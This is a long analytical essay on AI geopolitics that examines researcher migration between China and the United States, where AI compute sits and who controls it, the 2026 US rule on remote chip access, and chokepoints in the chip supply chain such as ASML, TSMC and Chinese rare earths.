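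Movement between China and the United States is still mostly toward the United States. For each researcher with an American first degree who works in China, about 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) presents the 30-to-one figure as a sign of China's trouble attracting foreigners, but part of the gap arises because China educated more than four times as many of the authors as the United States did. Allowing for that, a China-educated author is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated author is to work in China.

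Some of the few who went to China may also be Chinese citizens who returned home after a first degree in America. If so, China attracts even fewer foreigners than the ratio suggests. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) lists the special visas and research grants China offers. Even so, only 118 of the 4,174 authors working in China (about 3%) took their first degree elsewhere, compared with 2,300 of 3,514 (65%) in the United States.

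### Who works inside the labs

Many NeurIPS authors are students or professors who have never worked on a frontier model. DeepSeek names the researchers behind its models in its papers, so it is possible to study one frontier team directly. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, Johnston and Zegart traced the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers. They found career records for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had spent some time at an American institution. This group had the most citations, averaging 4,108 each, and most of its members were in China by 2026.

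Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave". Their data cannot show how often researchers leave. They report that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but anyone who writes papers for a company in China is likely to live there. A Chinese researcher who studied at Stanford and stayed in California would probably not be in the sample. The study is much better evidence that a Chinese lab can build competitive models with a team trained mostly at home.

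American training still contributed to DeepSeek's work. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, had a foreign degree. Both findings could be right, because they cover different groups and a person can work or visit abroad without earning a degree there.

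The evidence for American labs is patchier. The Economist checked 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half the share among conference authors at American institutions, even though it counts any degree and not just the first. But the list also includes marketing, design and management staff, so the share among researchers could be considerably higher. According to a leaked staff list, half the members of the superintelligence team that Meta set up in mid-2025 were from China. Meta recruited well-known researchers for that team, many of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is not typical of American labs.

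Conference papers are a poor measure of talent at labs that have stopped publishing their main results. An engineer who improves the training of an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic may have no recent papers, while a doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as elite talent. The Economist adds that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and that the Chinese practice of publishing models may extend to research. These factors would make China's share of conference authors larger than its share of the people who build frontier models.

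In 2022 Google came first in the ranking of institutions, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua held the first two places, and Google, in seventh, was the only company left in the top ten. American companies kept hiring researchers in those years, so they probably fell in the ranking partly because they published less.

Researchers who change labs take unpublished knowledge with them. Most moves are between labs in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, but some researchers leave American companies for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and in December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, previously at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Such moves weaken the premise that national efforts are separate, because one experienced person can save a rival lab months of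 failed experiments.

### Borders around people

Both governments have tried to control these movements. Chinese students began facing long visa delays in 2018, as Sheehan and Zhuang recount, and US prosecutors charged a number of Chinese researchers in cases that often failed. In 2020 President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government associates with China's military. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' links to China. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the visa American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

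China restricts foreign travel by some people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company or its parent. Both stories relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people were affected. A year later, China also reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

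These policies had an uncertain effect on the overall numbers. Ma and Yang suggest that a growing share of Chinese graduates stay home because of tighter American visa rules and better jobs in China, but their data cannot separate the two causes. Chinese researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting work and being close to family. According to 凤凰网, Ma nevertheless wants Washington to revoke the 2020 order because America's progress at the frontier depends heavily on researchers from China.

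### More national in China than in America

AI researchers increasingly work in their home countries, mostly because of China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of authors working outside their home country fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. Since then, China's share of the authors has grown, and a larger share of its graduates have stayed. About 97% of the authors who work in China also took their first degree there, so defining "Chinese talent" by education or by workplace gives nearly the same group of people.

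The term "American talent" is much looser. It covers people who work in the United States, mostly for American employers, but nearly two-thirds of the conference authors among them earned their first degree abroad. By the test from the Manhattan Project, this makes the talent less American only if a foreign supplier can withdraw it. Beijing has little power to call home researchers who have settled in California, and most of those whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed have stayed. Beijing can do more to keep the next group from leaving China. Washington can also turn that group away, and its visa rules apply to researchers from every other country.

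## Where computing power sits and who controls it

A researcher who joins a foreign lab usually has to move, but a lab can use chips in another country without sending anyone there. Cloud companies fill data centres with chips and rent them out over the internet, so engineers in Beijing can train a model on machines in Jakarta. "A country's compute" is therefore ambiguous until one has answered five questions:

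- Whose territory is the data centre on?
- Who owns the data centre, meaning the building and its power supply?
- Who owns the chips inside it?
- Who rents the chips and decides what they run?
- Whose law can switch them off?

For a supercomputer in a government laboratory, all five answers are usually the same country. For rented chips they often differ.

### A Chinese lab's chips in Indonesia

Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, had a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped the deal in November 2026, the same week the US government announced a rule against such rentals.

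Moonshot, a Chinese company, could not lawfully have bought the chips in Jakarta without US permission, but it could rent them there without a licence. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the agency had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

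So someone else has to own the chips. The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company whose main owners are Qatari and Hong Kong groups, bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for about $100 million, and a Shanghai company called INF Tech was to use them. These chips would count as Indonesia's by ownership, or as Qatar's and Hong Kong's if ownership is traced to the parent companies, but as China's by use.

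Several governments could stop a rental like this. Indonesia can close the building, and China can forbid a Beijing company from sending its work abroad. The United States can now also stop it through the chips.

### An American lab's campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi inside a larger five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the cluster, and OpenAI would operate it with the American cloud company Oracle.

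Here the territory and the building are Emirati, and the main user is American. Ownership of the chips varies by batch. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The United States requires a licence to ship such chips to the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, with security and reporting conditions.

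American law also binds the operators. Under a 2018 law, US courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. But the Emirates could still cut the power or send police into the building, and OpenAI's American nationality would be little help if that happened.

| | Moonshot's planned rental in Indonesia | OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
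| Territory | Indonesia | United Arab Emirates |
| Owner of the data centre | A company other than Moonshot | G42 (Emirati) |
| Owner of the chips | A company other than Moonshot | G42 or American companies |
| User | Moonshot (Chinese) | Mainly OpenAI (American) |
| Law that can stop it | Indonesia, China, United States | United Arab Emirates, United States |

Territory matters for security as well as law. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. The war with Iran made this a practical concern in the Gulf. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of the research group's work, judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail data centre construction worldwide but could slow it in the region.

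### National shares by territory

Most published figures for national compute measure only where the machines are. In May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, according to Epoch AI. A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work as one machine. The figures come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists about 500 clusters found in public sources, an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose clusters of American chips, so the dataset may understate China's share. The paper warns that a cluster's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because many clusters are available through the cloud.

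Epoch AI's newest figures, published in October 2026, use a different method, based on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that mounts a finished chip with its memory, so these records show roughly where the chips go next. By this count, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the data, adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average.

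The 15% figure measures clusters that existed at one moment, and the 10% figure measures chips that arrived over several years, so the two do not show that China's share fell.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (a leading chip of 2022). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12%. That is close to the customs figure, but the range of smuggling estimates is wide enough to move it by several percentage points.

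Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Such rentals were mostly legal at the time. A count by territory assigns the rented chips to the host country, so it understates the computing power Chinese labs can use.

Cruder rankings can be badly wrong. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, put the Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That would make each chip more than 120 times as powerful as an H100, and the Emirati total larger than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world. The ranking apparently included planned sites at their full future size. Counting data centres is no better. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but they differ enormously in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger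 in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

### From territory to ownership

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control of AI compute into three levels: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. The study covers nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

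ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine providers had 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large, interconnected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had specialised AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had chips suited only to running them.

AI compute is located in 33 countries, but far fewer have companies that operate it. The New York Times, reporting the Oxford data in June 2025, wrote that American companies operated 87 AI hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. A cloud region that a government counts as national infrastructure may therefore be run by an American company on American chips.

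The study counts regions, not chips, so a small installation weighs as much as a huge one. It also leaves out private data centres, where companies such as Meta train their own models. It is good evidence about which countries depend on foreign providers, but weaker evidence about how much compute each has.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tracks who has acquired the leading AI chips. Epoch AI calculated from company disclosures and analysts' estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The total American share must be higher, because the 71% excludes companies such as xAI.

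The United States ranks first by both territory and ownership, and its share is similar either way. For smaller countries, the choice of measure matters a great deal. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found the same split between territory and ownership in the positions countries hold in the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished products. Companies headquartered in Switzerland held nine positions, but Swiss territory hosted only one. Vietnam showed the reverse, with one position held by its companies and four hosted on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

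Ownership doesn't determine who uses the chips either. According to Epoch AI, most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use to train and run their models. Anthropic, for instance, rents from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI argues in a separate analysis that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs, although their share may grow quickly. Cloud companies also rent chips to thousands of ordinary businesses and use some themselves for their own products.

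If the United States has seven times China's compute, the best American lab doesn't necessarily have seven times as much as the best Chinese one. The national total would be the relevant number if a government could pool all the chips on its territory for one project, but no government has done so. Until one does, the total mostly indicates how much compute a country's labs could rent if they had the money.

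Some writers prefer a unit larger than the country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) considers the compute of democracies as a group and argues that they have a narrow window to pull ahead. An alliance is a sensible unit for chips that an American company keeps in, say, Norway. It works less well for the Gulf and much of Southeast Asia, where the host countries are neither full American allies nor clearly democracies.

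### The US rule on remote access

Until late 2026, American law let Chinese labs rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required approved buyers of chips in China to screen out unauthorised remote users, but it left the larger rental gap open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule intended to close that gap, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

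The rule regulates the movement of chips rather than contracts to rent computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute, and that this compute will serve a company with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies regardless of where the data centre is or who owns it.

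"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units. About 760 H200s would therefore reach the threshold, whereas companies train frontier models on clusters of tens of thousands of chips. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total roughly seven times the threshold.

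Several provisions stop obvious ways around the threshold:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- A change of use counts as well. If a Malaysian company imports chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese lab, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not the original importer.
- Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. This one doesn't, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server changes nothing.

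The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limits on remote access, which should help Chinese companies that depend on them.

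Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule works abroad largely through that threat, because American officials cannot directly shut down a data centre in Johor but can deny its owner the next generation of chips, which most owners will want. Stan adds that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, and that offending companies could end up on the Entity List, a blacklist for American exports.

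A company that plans to close after this generation of chips has less to fear. The legal basis may also be weaker than the rule's wording suggests. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals "contestable", and the agency would find it awkward to punish companies for conduct that its own advice had allowed since 2009.

### What the rule may do to Moonshot

Moonshot had been looking for chips in several places. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused it of using servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly for training (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). In early November *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was approaching cloud companies in Europe, which American law did not yet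 restrict. Days later Bloomberg described documents showing that Moonshot had arranged to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

The new rule seems to have affected Moonshot at once, since the company gave up the Indonesian deal within days. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing.

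The rule allows rentals below the threshold and licences above it, so it need not cut Moonshot off entirely. A lab that releases half as often might also improve more with each release. Nobody outside Moonshot can check its estimate, which could be too pessimistic if the company hopes to persuade the US government to relax the rule, or too optimistic if it wants to reassure investors.

The rule may also hamper training more than everyday use. Training a large model normally needs thousands of closely connected chips, which the threshold covers. Answering users' questions also takes many chips, but a lab can split that work among unconnected data centres and perhaps stay under the limit in each. *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Moonshot mainly wanted European capacity for running models, though it also asked about training clusters.

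### Two readings of the same chips

One can read this history as evidence against using the nation-state as the unit of analysis. Cloud computing loosened the tie between a lab and its territory. For years a lab in Beijing could train on American chips in a third country, in machines owned by investors from a fourth, and a map of data centres would have shown none of this.

The rule supports the opposite reading, because it shows a state deciding who may use its chips abroad. But it is evidence mainly for the importance of American law and of where the customer is headquartered, and much less for the importance of the country where the chips sit. Indonesia hosted the data centre and lost the business without changing any law of its own. Territory alone lets a government shut a data centre down, but the government may have no say over whether anyone supplies the chips.

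If the reported forecast is roughly right, Moonshot's pace depends on a supply of computing power that Washington can interrupt and that China cannot easily replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By the test from the Manhattan Project, this dependence is a reason not to credit Moonshot's capabilities wholly to China. Yet it also makes the United States a more plausible player in a race, since it can slow a Chinese lab without slowing its own labs nearly as much. Most of the cost falls on Nvidia and on data-centre owners in countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia.

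## What the chip supply chain does to national independence

The United States can cut Moonshot off from Nvidia's chips, but it could not make those chips alone. Making an advanced AI chip depends on companies in at least seven countries, and at several steps one or two companies do nearly all the work.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its B300, a Blackwell chip, in California, mostly with software from two other Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

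To turn the design into silicon, a factory needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use it, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. ASML delivered only 48 of these machines in 2025. They are Dutch mainly because ASML assembles them in the Netherlands. The company has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, but Winston reports that each of the hardest parts has just one qualified supplier. The light source comes from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, according to PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding*. It makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser from the German company TRUMPF, up to 60,000 times a second. ZEISS, also German, makes the mirrors that guide the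 light.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make Nvidia's chips. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 75% of the revenue of companies that make chips to other firms' designs, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research. The market researcher IDC forecasts a 44% share for TSMC this year, but in a broader market that includes companies making chips of their own design (Zeng, 2026). Neither figure isolates AI chips, where TSMC's share is higher because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on it.

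The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the HBM market, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). TSMC then packages the processor and memory together, mostly in Taiwan.

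Japan supplies many of the materials used to make chips. By common industry estimates, Japanese companies make about 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the chip's pattern is printed. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the base under the chip.

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chips contain little of these metals, but the motors that position wafers inside chip-making machines use rare-earth magnets. At the other end of the supply chain, operators of large American data centres imported about $45 billion of AI-related goods from China last year, including computer hardware and cooling systems, down from about $55 billion two years earlier. These figures come from *US wants to beat China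 in AI* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report.

### How dependence becomes coercion

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut others off. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states exploit such steps in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They were responding to an older hope that trade would make states too dependent on each other to use force or threats.

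They argue that newcomers to a global network gain most by connecting to whatever is already well connected, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Each hub is subject to some state's law. If that state also has the agencies and legal powers to exploit the hub, it can watch what others send through or shut them out. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging network that banks use to arrange payments. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure, and Iran had no good substitute.

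Chokepoints in the chip industry are more likely to erode than SWIFT's hold on bank messaging, provided that the excluded country has enough money, engineers and time. A rival to ASML needs only to master the technique and sell to a single customer, whereas a rival to SWIFT, however good its software, is useless until other banks join it.

### American controls on chips and machines

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. American companies design most of these chips but make few of them, so the controls depend on the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses tools from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam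 Research or KLA. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make a leading AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea.

American companies now have about ten times as much processing power for AI as Chinese ones, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in *US wants to beat China in AI*. Export controls cannot explain the whole gap. The same article reports that China's six largest AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not have afforded as many chips even without the controls.

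China adapted partly by evasion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processors that ended up with Huawei. Chinese factories also get more out of the older ASML machines they can still import. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* describes how they split a pattern into several printing steps to make finer circuits, though this makes production slower and more complicated.

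By late 2026 Chinese companies had taken over much of their home market for AI chips. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admits that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). But American bans and Beijing's push for self-reliance have driven Nvidia out of much of that market, so sales there are weak evidence of quality. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running a language model. On 4-bit numbers it has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of plan.

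Memory is the harder problem for China. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. But Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reported in September that Chinese companies had raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50% because of the cost of memory from global suppliers.

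China would need even longer to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips, and that the government was aiming for chips by 2028. Besides copying the light source, China would have to replace ASML's thousands of specialised suppliers.

US export controls have so far given the United States a lead in hardware and Chinese chipmakers a protected market. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review by a critic of the policy, puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. Sales to China have suffered, but demand elsewhere has been strong enough that TSMC and ASML both reported rapid growth in 2026.

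Washington hasn't applied the controls consistently either. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in the summer, and now allows sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Congress may soon tighten the controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

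### The Netherlands and ASML

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 the Dutch government has also restricted exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. On paper, the Netherlands has the kind of power that Farrell and Newman describe, since it governs the only supplier of a machine that every maker of leading AI chips needs.

American lawmakers want the Dutch to go further, and in April 2026 they introduced the MATCH Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making tools in China. If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment anyway. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.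 On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but his cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

The Dutch have reason to prepare, because ASML needs its San Diego light source and other American technology. Washington can therefore threaten the company that gives the Netherlands its leverage. A state that governs a hub in the supply chain is still vulnerable if another state governs something the hub needs.

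IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The company could absorb the loss more easily than before. China's share of its revenue will fall from nearly a third in 2025 to about a fifth this year, while quarterly profit has more than doubled to €5 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but Huawei's growth since Nvidia's retreat from China suggests he may be right that limits give Chinese firms more reason to develop their own tools, even if lithography machines are much harder to copy than processors.

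### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. By May the resulting magnet shortage had stopped production at a Ford factory in Chicago for a week.

In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. That claim is China's version of the American foreign direct product rule. China also introduced case-by-case reviews for rare earths used to make advanced processors and memory chips.

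The October controls were mostly useful as a threat. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended them for a year. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China also extended by two months, to 27 January, its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. The April licences remain in force, as does a ban on exports to American military users.

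China got Washington to set aside one export control, but the main restrictions on AI chips and machines stayed in place. The deal also covered tariffs, so it is hard to tell how much the rare earths contributed.

The United States adapted by paying for a domestic supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so the dependence on China will continue for some time. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that American controls push a cornered China to look for leverage of its own. China's rare-earth controls fit that account, although tariffs were the more immediate provocation in April.

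### Who could stop production

People draw opposite conclusions from these facts. One argument holds that the country is too small a unit:

1. A country has a frontier AI capability of its own only if it can keep that capability going without other countries' consent.
2. Advanced AI needs a continuing supply of chips that no country can make alone.
3. So no country has a frontier AI capability of its own.

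The opposing argument holds that chokepoints make particular countries matter more:

1. A few states govern steps that nobody else can quickly replace.
2. By withholding those steps, they can change what companies elsewhere are able to build.
3. So one has to know what those states want in order to predict who will build what.

Both depend on who could stop production, how fast, and how much they would hurt themselves by doing it. The timings below are rough estimates, except the Chinese one, which is based on what happened in 2025.

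| State | What it could withhold | When it would hurt | Cost to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, design software, chip-making tools | At once for new chips; months for factories without parts and servicing | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and servicing | Years for new machines; months for servicing | About a fifth of ASML's sales, if it cut off only China |
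| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Months | Its largest industry and perhaps American protection |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Months | Its largest export industry |
| Japan | Photoresist and other materials | Weeks or months, depending on stocks | Modest sales, but damage to its closest partners |
| China | Refined rare earths and gallium | Under two months for some carmakers; probably longer for chipmakers | Modest sales, and new competitors |

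Chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so none of these states could stop a model from running by withholding supplies. If Taiwan's factories closed tomorrow, American companies would still have most of the world's AI compute, and their rivals would be short of new chips too. The United States would lose the ability to keep expanding. The first argument therefore shows only that no country can renew its capability alone, even though a country may already have that capability.

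The argument gets stronger over a longer period. Intel and Samsung could in principle replace TSMC, but neither could quickly match its volume. Both brought products with 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Taiwan's government is unlikely to choose to stop exports, so the greater danger is a war or a Chinese blockade. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American labs were close to AGI.

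The case that states matter is convincing for the United States and China, which can both hurt a rival quickly while keeping most of their own industry going. It is much weaker for Taiwan and South Korea, which control supplies that are harder to replace but would ruin their own economies by cutting them off. The Netherlands could withstand cutting off China, but it could not defy Washington for long. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI, so the others can only choose among forms of "managed dependency". The United States and China are not independent yet either, since China lacks EUV machines and the United States lacks enough factories, but for now they have the advantage of being able to retaliate.

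The two arguments are compatible because they concern different roles of the state. Dependence on foreign suppliers limits what a country can claim as a holder of capabilities, but the country can still be a player, and a government that fears losing its supply has more reason to act like one.

### Whether an alliance is the better unit

Together, the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can do every advanced step in making an AI chip. They still need Chinese minerals, but those are easier to replace than TSMC or ASML. This group is a more accurate unit of analysis than any single country for who can produce frontier hardware.

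The nation-state is a less convincing unit for analyzing who controls the resulting compute and models. Only 12% of the machines ASML shipped in 2025 went to the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, yet most of the computing power ends up there. Although ASML is a Dutch company, building the machines gives the Dutch government no share of that compute and no say over the models that companies train on it.

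These states also don't act as one. They have nothing like the joint committee and mutual veto of the Quebec Agreement, and Taiwan has no formal defence treaty with the United States. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined an American chip pact and Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. South Korea has its own reasons for caution because Samsung and SK Hynix both run memory factories in China. Allies have also used chokepoints against each other. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour, and South Korean companies responded by looking for other suppliers.

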